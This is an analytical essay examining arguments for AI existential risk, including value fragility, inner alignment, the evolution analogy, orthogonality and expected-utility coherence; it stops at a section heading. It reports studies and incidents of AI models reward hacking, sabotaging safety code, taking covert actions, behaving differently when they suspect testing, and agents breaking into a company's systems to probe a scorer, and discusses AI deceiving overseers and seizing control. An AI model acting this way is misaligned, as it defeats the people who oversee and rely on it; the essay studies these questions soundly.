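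Other writers who revised the case for AI risk claimed less than the philosopher Nick Bostrom had in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom assumed a sharp jump in ability and concluded that catastrophe was likely. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces how the arguments changed after the book. Some later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped the assumption of a jump, and they seemed undecided about whether the resulting harm would count as an existential risk. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel reported that he no longer found the book's central argument very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. Adamczewski found it unclear which of the arguments motivated people working on AI risk, and asked them to say.

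How an author came to a conclusion matters when readers have to rely on the author's judgement, as they partly do with a claim of near-certainty. Readers who can check every step of the argument can ignore it, since a true conclusion stays true however its author reached it. Harms wrote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. As his colleagues, they presumably know the published premises well, so Yudkowsky's extra confidence probably depends on his own judgement of how much those premises prove.

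Dated statements would help most. If Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI which learned about human values from human writing would be much less dangerous, his later lack of relief would count heavily against him. It would count in his favour if he had written then that such learning would make no difference, for the same reason he gives now. A record of his estimates would also help, because someone who follows the evidence should sometimes get good news and lower their estimate. Harms offered Collier a bet on whether alignment researchers think they have solved alignment for present models. This is the right kind of offer, but Harms could win the bet without doom being any more likely. A more useful commitment would list results that researchers could obtain within a few years and specify which would bring the estimate below 50%.

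## The view that the argument was rebuilt around training

To build an AI that is good for people, engineers have to describe what is good for people in terms a computer can use, and then get the computer to pursue it. Supporters of a third view think that Yudkowsky's early essays are mostly about the first step. They say that since deep learning took over, he has worried more about getting a trained system to adopt any chosen goal, and that the case for doom now depends on this second difficulty.

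Both steps have to succeed, so

P(good goals) = P(description) · P(adoption | description).

Suppose that in 2008 somebody gave each step a 10% chance, or 1% overall. If they later raised the first figure to 90% because of language models, the overall chance would rise to 9%. But if they also decided that training makes adoption harder, and cut the second figure to 2%, the overall chance would be only 1.8%. A person can accept that computers have become far better at describing human values and barely change their forecast, provided they have a good argument for lowering the second figure.

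### A future without boredom

Natural selection favours whichever genes leave the most copies. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay from November 2007, Yudkowsky asked why people nevertheless want so many other things. He answered that early brains could not work out that eating in autumn would help them have children the following summer, but genes that made food taste good got them to eat without that foresight. People came to have curiosity, love for their children and a liking for sex in a similar way, because each used to be correlated with reproduction. They now pursue these things for their own sake, often while using contraception, and Yudkowsky was glad that they do.

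*Complexity of value*, an online introduction to the idea, illustrates the variety of human values with a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship and a just distribution of goods.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all of human morality but no boredom, by which he meant the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would replay one superb experience until the end of time. The reasoning is easy to reproduce. Suppose the mind can choose its experiences x₁, x₂, … freely and wants to maximise their total worth,

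v(x₁) + v(x₂) + v(x₃) + …

The total is largest when the same best experience is added every time. If that experience scores 10 and a million others score 9.9, the mind never picks any of the others. A person would pick some of them, because the tenth repeat of an experience is worth less to a person than the first.

In his two other examples, a mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover without caring whether it had, or it might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether the second was possible. He thought there was more than one omission that would ruin the future by itself, but not that every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first.

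Complexity and fragility are different properties. A glossary entry also called *Complexity of value* defines complexity as high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that produces the thing is long. It compares fragility to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% like your friend. A photograph is also complex, but a few wrong pixels don't spoil it. So the length of Frankena's list doesn't show that values are fragile, and Yudkowsky needed examples like boredom to make that case.

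Even if Yudkowsky was right that value is fragile, it does not follow that everyone dies. An AI that lacks only the human value of boredom might keep people alive and give them the same wonderful afternoon forever. That would be a terrible waste, but some people would survive, which is all he asks for in the 2022 list. Fragility alone therefore doesn't imply extinction, and he must also show that the AI would lack much more than one human value.

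Complexity of value is still a premise in item 24 of MIRI's edition of the list, where Yudkowsky distinguishes two plans. The first is to build an AI that wants what people would want after long reflection, and can therefore act without supervision. He rejects it because human values are too complicated to teach on the first try, whether by hand or from data. The second is to build an AI that doesn't share all our values but lets people correct it. He objects that accepting correction gets in the way of almost any goal, so he expects the habit to break in a capable system. He compares it to training a machine on arithmetic and making it believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. This second objection doesn't depend on complexity of value, so rejecting that premise answers only his objection to the first plan.

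### What a low loss leaves open

Suppose engineers train a robot to lead people out of burning buildings, using only buildings with a green sign over the exit. A robot whose goal is to reach the exit would behave the same in training as one whose goal is to reach green signs. Both would have a loss of zero, so gradient descent would not correct either. The engineers would discover the difference only when the robot led someone to a green sign that wasn't over an exit, such as an advertisement.

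*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, named the inner alignment problem, which arises when a trained network is itself an optimiser. MIRI's glossary for the paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective it represents. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser" and its objective the "mesa-objective". Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that outer alignment means matching the loss function to what people want, while inner alignment means matching the objective a model actually pursues to the loss function. Engineers can write the loss function but not the mesa-objective.

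In the paper, Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and left open whether advanced systems would become optimisers at all. If they rarely do, inner alignment is not a concern. If engineers can prevent systems from becoming optimisers, that may work better than trying to give an optimiser the right objective, because a system that isn't optimising may never push its objective to a harmful extreme.

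Three years later Yudkowsky was much more confident. He wrote in item 16 that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that function in new circumstances, and that the first solutions training finds will not be inner-aligned. In item 17 he added that nobody has a general way to put a chosen property inside a network or to verify that it is there. Engineers can only reward behaviour they can see, and a system deliberately fooling them would show the same behaviour as one that had the property.

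In several neighbouring items, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect tests to settle the matter. Engineers can't risk a thousand failed attempts at the one task that matters, so they have to practise on something safer. Greater intelligence also changes a system's circumstances, because it gives the system new options. And an AI can't seriously weigh a takeover until it could carry one out. Engineers could stage a fake opportunity and train against the bad response, but he expects the resulting patch to fail in a much more capable system.

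In item 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that if deceiving the programmers appears about midway through the problems of superintelligence, around half of those problems will appear only after the AI has begun to hide things. This is a guess about one problem's place in an unknown order, so the figure of half deserves little weight. The concern behind it is reasonable, though, and Yudkowsky says it would help if researchers could predict the later problems and produce them early, in the laboratory.

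The description problem also remains. When people score an AI's answers, it can get a high score by doing good work, by deceiving them, or by taking control of the scoring, and Yudkowsky argues in items 18 and 19 that the score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Item 20 concerns ordinary mistakes in scoring. If people reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, then "say what people will approve of" predicts their scores better than "say what is true", and more data of the same kind would reinforce the wrong lesson. An AI that perfectly learned the goal in the data would then be inner-aligned and still dangerous.

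### Why ability might go further than good goals

Yudkowsky's slogan for the danger is that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and he explains why in item 21. An AI with a false belief about how bridges work will make bad predictions wherever it goes, and it can learn from those failures that something is wrong. The robot that values green signs gets no such correction once it leaves training, because it can pursue green signs with perfect efficiency and never meet a contradiction. In item 22 he adds that intelligence has a fairly simple core that is useful almost everywhere, and that there is no equally simple core of good values for training to find.

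He is right about the difference between beliefs and goals, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. But developers can keep training a system after they release it, so they can keep correcting a bad goal. Yudkowsky would answer that the system may fool them (item 18) or that its ability may jump before they notice (item 15). Without these further claims, his slogan describes a risk that developers could manage.

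Understanding people is also a capability. If an AI's understanding of physics carries over to new situations, its understanding of what humans would object to should too. The disagreement is about whether it will act on that knowledge.

### Evolution as the one known case

Yudkowsky supports all this with the history of human beings. Natural selection favoured nothing except reproduction, and it produced people who invented contraception.

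The observation already appears in the early essays. On 11 November 2007 Yudkowsky posted *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, named after a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Taste buds that led people to scarce sugar and fat fifty thousand years ago now lead them to ice cream, which contains more of both than anything their ancestors ate. He compared such adaptations to a screwdriver, which was designed for a purpose but doesn't contain that purpose and won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often explains these ideas, connects the essay with mesa-optimisers through the example of an animal that got its hunger from evolution but worked out for itself how to get cheese from a fridge.

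Yudkowsky's use of the observation changed. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, posted two days after the essay on taste buds, he used it to explain why human values are complicated, and he blamed natural selection for being stupid. He wrote that a human engineer would have stated the goal of reproduction explicitly and let the brain reason from there. Engineers could still hope to do this for an AI if they wrote its goals themselves. They can't with deep learning, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was treating the same history as a forecast of what gradient descent will do. This is good evidence for the third view, because he used an old premise for a new purpose when the technology changed.

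The 2007 essay also contains a reason to doubt the forecast. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Our ancestors could hardly have aimed at reproductive fitness without the idea of it. But a language model already has concepts of honesty and kindness when its developers start rewarding those traits, so training can attach the reward to those concepts.

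Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a broader objection in 2023. Natural selection acts on genes, which contain hardly any of what a person knows or wants. Genes build a brain with certain rewards, and the brain learns the rest in a single lifetime. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that hold a network's knowledge and habits, so it has far more control over the result than natural selection does. Pope also denied that ice cream shows a goal going wrong in a new environment, because people today learn to like ice cream by growing up around it, rather than learning their desires on the savannah and then moving to a modern environment. He thought the way a person's values develop from the brain's rewards was a better guide to AI than the way genes produced brains.

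Yudkowsky had anticipated this type of objection, predicting in item 15 that readers would say gradient descent "has less of an information bottleneck". He answered that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that the resulting goals diverged from the process's aim late and suddenly, just as people were becoming powerful. But the only example need not be a close analogy, and Pope gave specific reasons why this one isn't. His objection weakens the example of the green signs much less, because gradient descent can have complete control over every weight and still have no way to select between two goals that fit the data equally well.

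Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human ability. This example is more awkward for Yudkowsky than dog breeding, because the breeders get smarter along with the people they breed.

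Duncan Sabien of MIRI, again speaking for himself, replied with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers could evolve bright orange coats and still be camouflaged. He expects developers to get what they select for, along with surprises in everything they forget to check. Dog breeders who wanted the look of a bulldog also got its breathing problems, even though they began with an animal they knew. Networks, in his view, start from almost nothing, so a huge variety of inner workings could pass the same tests.

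A critic answered that it matters how simple those inner workings are. Training tends to find simple functions, and separate training runs produce more similar networks than one might have guessed in 2006. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that separately trained networks can be connected by a path along which the loss stays low. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that different networks learn such similar internal representations that one can reuse another's without more training. The critic concluded that counting the networks that would pass a test doesn't show that alignment will fail, but did not claim that alignment is easy.

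The critic is right about counting, but the simplest function might still be a bad one. If training gives each goal that fits the data a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to describe it, then a rival goal ten bits shorter than the one developers want is 1,024 times as likely. Complexity of value then matters again, since a goal with many parts has a long description. But the length depends on what the network has already learned. If it has learned what people mean by kindness, the goal's description only needs to refer to that concept, and the reference might be short. But the same network has also learned what people tend to approve of, and a reference to that might be just as short. Real training is messier than this formula, but the formula suggests where to look for evidence.

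### Knowing what people want and wanting it

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened the older case. He thought GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that developers could use its judgements. If the hard part had been putting human values into a form a computer could apply, much of it now looked easier than MIRI had suggested. His claim was about getting a usable description of those values early, and he did not accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

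Yudkowsky and his defenders replied that they had always expected an AI to know what people value and not care. There is early evidence for this in the comments on his 2008 essay "Magical Categories", where Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Shane Legg that an unfriendly AI would form accurate models of human moral reasoning so that it could manipulate people. He said it would work out what people could be made to believe, but would have no reason to work out what they would want if they knew all the facts.

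But the essay itself supports Barnett. Yudkowsky wrote there that novices see Friendly AI as forcing an AI to obey, whereas "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He thought that no set of examples available during an AI's "childhood" could fully mark out a category like "good". This is a claim about what an AI can learn from data, and a reader in 2008 could reasonably have expected such learning to be very hard for machines.

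One of Yudkowsky's defenders tried to reconcile the passages by focusing on when an AI would come to understand human values. On this reading, Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand them eventually, but only once it was too powerful for anybody to change its goals. The defender conceded that the AIs of 2022 had picked up fuzzy human concepts surprisingly well while still being bad at much else, but he doubted that they understood goodness in the sense of what people would want after long reflection, which even very clever people don't know.

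This narrows the dispute but doesn't remove Barnett's point. An AI that understands ordinary morality while it is still weak can grade another system's answers, flag harmful plans and explain its verdicts. Nobody had such a tool in 2008. "A superintelligence would know and not care" is a fair reply to the claim that knowledge guarantees good behaviour, but Barnett didn't make that claim.

The tool becomes less useful the harder another system searches for its mistakes. If a judge wrongly gives full marks to only one answer in a thousand, a system that tries a million answers and keeps the highest scorer will still have about a thousand of those mistakes to choose from. *Value is Fragile* is relevant again here, because a small error in the description can decide the result under heavy optimisation. Barnett's argument therefore justifies a higher P(description), especially for AIs that don't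 search very hard, but P(adoption | description) has to be estimated from other evidence.

### Goals that training has produced

Some of that evidence began to appear in 2025, when Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant provides insecure code without a warning. When they then asked it a selected set of open questions on other topics, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for a class, although the code was the same.

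Nobody had chosen hostility to people as a goal, and the loss measured only the text of the coding examples, so this result supports Yudkowsky's claim that training can instill more than developers ask for. It is weaker evidence that the extra goals will be alien. The model's bad answers fit together much as a human villain's would, which suggests it had learned from human writing which kinds of conduct go together, and good conduct may spread in the same way.

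Later that year researchers at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing such tests in coding tasks they had used to train real products. The model learned to cheat, and in a separate trial it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same, so the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned, as Hubinger and colleagues had warned. But the developers could change what it learned by adding a sentence, which gives some support to the view that people can learn to control what training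 produces.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against covert action before it answered. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such thoughts make covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested, as in item 17. A drop this large would still be surprising if developers had no influence over what a model does.

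A more serious incident happened outside any experiment on goals. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI hadn't asked for that, but the goal isn't arbitrary, since training rewards high scores. It resembles the problem in items 18 and 19, where a system pursues the measure of success instead of the success people had in mind. METR's finding can't show whether the agents valued the score for its own sake, because an agent with quite different final goals might also try to do well in a test and would look the same from the outside.

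## Whether any argument could persuade every mind to be good

When people hear that training might give an AI a terrible goal, they often reply that a mind much cleverer than ours would notice the goal was stupid or wrong and give it up. If they are right, the worst failures of training would correct themselves as the AI became more intelligent. Yudkowsky once hoped for something like this. In June 2008 he listed his 1996 self among people who wanted to create an entirely free AI, so that it could find its own way to virtue. By then he thought the hope was a mistake, and he explained why in two essays posted on consecutive days.

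### The little gray man

In the first essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky wrote that asking what AIs will do is a trick question. He argued that people resemble each other because they all have the same brain design, but "AI" covers nearly every other way of making a mind, much like a word for everything that isn't a duck. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, since people and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. One commenter agreed that there are a great many possible minds but thought the example proved nothing, since *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu aren't similar just because both contain the word "the".

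The next day, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky applied the idea to persuasion. A mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event inside it. Suppose a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when a mind accepts an argument. Builders could make a second mind exactly like the first, except with a trapdoor under that transistor. When the second mind reaches the same point, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so it rejects the argument. This breaks no law of physics, because the builders put him there. They could do the same for any mind and any argument, so no argument persuades every possible mind.

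Yudkowsky thought people resist the conclusion that no argument could persuade every mind because they imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the program as a servant reads orders and refuses the unreasonable ones. He answered, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Programmers can build an AI that reviews its own code, but they also have to build the part that does the reviewing. He wrote that taking away all of a mind's assumptions would leave a rock rather than a perfectly impartial judge.

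He meant this to apply to beliefs as well as values. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule for estimating the chance that the next ball is red adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, which gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and answer 2/7, for instance if it had been certain from the start that each ball had an independent 2/7 chance of being red. It would then have no reason to change its estimate after any draw.

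### Two to the trillionth chances

Yudkowsky also argued from the number of minds that could be specified in a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) or fewer. There are 2 to the power of a trillion strings of exactly that length, a number with about 301 billion digits. A claim about every mind has that many chances to be false, because one exception refutes it, while a claim that at least one mind does something has as many chances to be true.

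To see why this seems so powerful, let N be the number of minds and q the chance that any one of them is an exception. If the minds were independent of one another, the chance of finding no exceptions would be

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in a billion and N is only a trillion, that is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

But possible minds aren't independent chances for a claim to fail, and most of those strings don't describe a mind at all. A claim can also be true of infinitely many cases. Every whole number above 1, for example, has exactly one factorisation into primes. A reader made this comparison in the comments on *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed. So the counting argument justifies suspicion of sweeping claims about minds, but the gray man has to provide the actual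 exception.

We can't infer from either argument how likely an AI company is to build a mind that ignores moral arguments. That depends on how people choose among the possible minds, as with the thousand possible goals considered earlier. An argument for kindness might persuade only one mind in Yudkowsky's collection, and every AI would still be kind if training always produced that mind.

Training is unlikely to produce the gray man by accident. If it favours short descriptions, as supposed earlier for goals, a trapdoor that takes 20 bits to describe makes a mind about a million times less likely. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a mind with no part that responds to moral arguments would ignore them without a trapdoor, and might be simpler than a mind that has such a part. This is a much better reason to worry, but it depends on which minds are simple, and the number of possible minds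 doesn't settle that.

### Clever and indifferent

The case for AI doom needs a mind that is both indifferent to people and clever enough to defeat them, but a mind that rejects every moral argument might also be incompetent at everything else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, and named this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allowed some exceptions. A very dim mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

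Bostrom explained what he meant by intelligence with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom could accept this, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that a good planner can have strange goals.

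Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He conceded that it is false if taken literally, so he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He then considered AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run and that pursues whatever reward it is given. If an agent like this had to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve some goal G, it should find an efficient one if one is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must then say that for some goals no efficient machine is possible, and that a whole society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build one. Armstrong found this extraordinarily hard to believe.

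Arbital has a simpler argument. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do useful science along the way. A machine that simply wanted paperclips could reason the same way without the payment. The "strong form" of the thesis adds that such a machine needn't be inefficient or have odd blind spots.

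This is much more convincing than counting minds. Arbital's page concedes that the vast number of possible minds gives someone who doubts orthogonality reason to accept at most an "Ultraweak" version, in which the strange minds might be feeble or very unlikely to occur. The later doom case therefore relies on a stronger claim than the gray man example supports, and the 2022 list takes that claim for granted.

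Paul Christiano thought the votes on Arbital giving the thesis a 99% probability were far too confident if it meant that a mind with any goal could be about as efficient as any other. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said 99% lightly. Christiano suggested that systems that only want to spread their own influence might have a lasting advantage, or that complicated goals might always make a system slightly less efficient. Such a loss of efficiency needn't be a disaster. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two, so a 5% handicap reduces a project's chance of being ahead only from 50% to about 48%.

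He added that if orthogonality fails, powerful minds are more likely to be incapable of holding human values than of wanting to make paperclips. A world in which they can't hold humane goals would be worse than the one Yudkowsky describes, though people usually treat doubts about orthogonality as good news.

### Separable in theory, related in practice

The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to confuse two claims. The first is that for almost any goal g, some highly intelligent mind could have it. The second is that intelligence and goals are unrelated among the minds people actually build, or

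P(g | high intelligence) = P(g).

Bostrom stated in a footnote that he was describing what is logically possible, though his picture of two axes along which minds "freely vary" can suggest the second claim. He also listed ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, such as learning what its designers intended, if they were competent, or whose brain they had copied. Armstrong expected designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, though his statement that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals can also suggest the second claim. He thought the thesis was mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, suggests that people still need the warning, because they seem to assume without saying so that a more capable AI will also be more moral.

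There is little reason to expect intelligence and goals to be unrelated in the AIs that companies make, since the same training affects both. Even if they were unrelated, that would not help the case for doom much. If 90 out of 100 weak AIs had goals people could live with, then about 90 out of 100 superintelligent AIs would too. Predicting near-certain doom requires arguing either that very few AIs have acceptable goals to begin with or that their goals get worse as they become more intelligent, and the second argument assumes that intelligence and goals are related.

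*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from the thesis. High intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI cares about human welfare or objects to seizing power. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing an AI that it won't do so. This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't justify extreme confidence that an AI will seek power.

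Other recent work treats orthogonality as a prediction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the decisions of language models, reports that its data appear to challenge that prediction. It concludes that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would have only a primitive understanding of morality or of its instructions. It reports that a language model, when asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, refused for the right moral reasons.

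Well-behaved chatbots cannot refute the claim that no argument could persuade every possible mind to be good. They are still relevant to what companies are likely to build, which matters more for the risk. But as with Barnett's argument about GPT-4, giving the right moral reasons is different from acting on them.

### Why arithmetic is different

A natural objection is that the gray man example applies equally to mathematics and science. Builders could put him under the transistor that accepts 2 + 2 = 4, so no argument in those fields persuades every possible mind either. Yudkowsky accepted this, as his example of the barrel shows, and concluded that whatever makes a belief valid or objective, it can't be the power to convince every possible mind. So the essay is no more evidence against objective moral truth than it is against the Earth being round.

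But the comparison raises a difficulty for him. A mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 is possible, though it couldn't build reliable bridges or conquer anyone. The case for ordinary arithmetic may persuade almost every mind that can cope with the real world. If something similarly pushes capable minds towards good goals, the gray man is irrelevant to the danger.

Arbital argues that observing the world can correct a mind's beliefs but not its goals. A mind that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to look up, and it will change its belief when it does. A mind that wants paperclips can make no comparable observation that would lead it to want something else, and it has a reason to keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he doesn't want people to be murdered. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a pill that would make it kind, because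 it would then make fewer paperclips. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the idea that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other in a way that would guarantee good goals. In a summary of the article, Dung compares an AI with a footballer who wants his team to win and so has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win.

This reasoning works well for a mind that has a definite goal and knows what that goal is. Bostrom observed that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. An AI with half-formed motives might be similar, and a moral argument could then change what it wanted. But a bad argument could also change what it wanted, so this is less reassuring than it first seems.

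Dealing with others may also change an agent's goals. If other agents can inspect its goals and will only make deals with agents that value keeping promises, it may be in its interest to start valuing promise-keeping for its own sake. Bostrom listed this among the exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. Self-interest can therefore lead to something like decency, but only in an agent that needs others and can't hide its goals from them. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be able to do without us and deceive us. Armstrong also pointed out that an AI that cooperates only as a means to its ends will stop once cooperation no longer serves them.

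*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more basic objection that intelligence and values can't be separated as completely as the paperclip story assumes. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well be true of everything that evolved, but sharks evolved too, so the values that come with intelligence might be like a shark's. If AIs acquire values in a similar way, we still need to know what their training makes them need.

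### If morality is objective

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AIs have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traced the disagreement to David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could value anything, and Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, a rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers sympathized more with Hume but said he couldn't be certain. He accepted that designers can keep a machine's goals separate from its reasoning,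 at least in limited systems, but he didn't think it obvious that every AI would have that design or that it would be an effective way to reach high intelligence.

For morality to save us in this way, five things have to be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- The AI discovers them.
- Discovering them gives it some motive to act on them.
- That motive is stronger than its other motives.
- The true morality requires it to let people live.

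Bostrom doubted the second and third. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

Realists often support the third with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung argues that people who use internalism this way misunderstand what it implies. A philosophically minded reader made a related correction on Arbital's page, describing internalism as a claim about what people mean when they call something right. An AI could predict perfectly what people would call right without making such a judgement itself. Even a mind that did make the judgement might have a stronger desire that overrode it.

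The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Chalmers thought there was a case that replacing people with other beings would be objectively good, at least if a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity. A perfectly moral superintelligence might accept that case and replace people.

Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their account, a machine that escapes our control must have general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about its own goals, but orthogonality is plausible only for skill at achieving goals that are already fixed. Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the usual argument is "very much alive and kicking". He seems to be right, because thinking about a goal doesn't commit anybody to changing it.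 A paperclip maximiser could reason well about whether paperclips matter and still decide whether to change its goal by how many paperclips would result.

### How much the doom case gains

Yudkowsky is probably right that a clever AI with a definite bad goal wouldn't reason its way out of it. But the doom case is that doom is nearly certain, so even a small chance that he is wrong weakens it somewhat. If someone gives each of the realist's five conditions a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That person can't consistently put the chance of doom above 92%. At 30% for each condition, the chance that all five hold is only about 0.24%, which makes practically no difference.

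The premise counts as reworded, because the later case needs capable minds that ignore morality, and the arguments from alien payments and Gandhi's pill support that claim much better than the argument from the gray man does. How much the doom case depends on the premise varies with how seriously one takes the realist's hope. Suppose the doom case gives a 95% chance of extinction while taking orthogonality for granted. Someone who instead gives the AI an 8% chance of reasoning its way to a goodness that spares us should lower the figure to about 87%, while someone who puts that chance at 1% should lower it to about 94%.

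For most people, then, the premise rules out one way of avoiding doom, which raises their estimate of its probability by a few percentage points. The other 87 points have to come from claims about what goals training produces and whether anyone can correct them in time.

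## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility

The argument from Gandhi's pill works only for a mind with definite goals. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to have them. For many years he argued from decision theory that an agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a very capable agent wouldn't do this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that any behaviour can count as consistent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has objected that some agents can break the rules of decision theory and lose nothing.

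### Four conditions and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices among gambles look as if somebody had calculated them. In their theory a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Thornley (EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out their four conditions, or axioms, which in plain terms are:

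- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
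- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem is that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

EU = Σ p(x) · u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x. EU is the expected utility.

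The utility numbers come from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose a holiday has a utility of 1 and staying at home has a utility of 0. If somebody is indifferent between a concert ticket and a 40% chance of the holiday (and otherwise staying at home), the concert has a utility of 0.4. We can then predict that they would give up the ticket for a 50% chance of the holiday. Doubling all the numbers would lead to the same predictions, so the units are arbitrary. The person doesn't have to calculate anything, since the theorem is only about what they choose.

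The theorem doesn't show that an agent must meet the conditions, or that anything bad happens to one that doesn't. People rely on money-pump arguments for those claims.

### Three dollars for nothing

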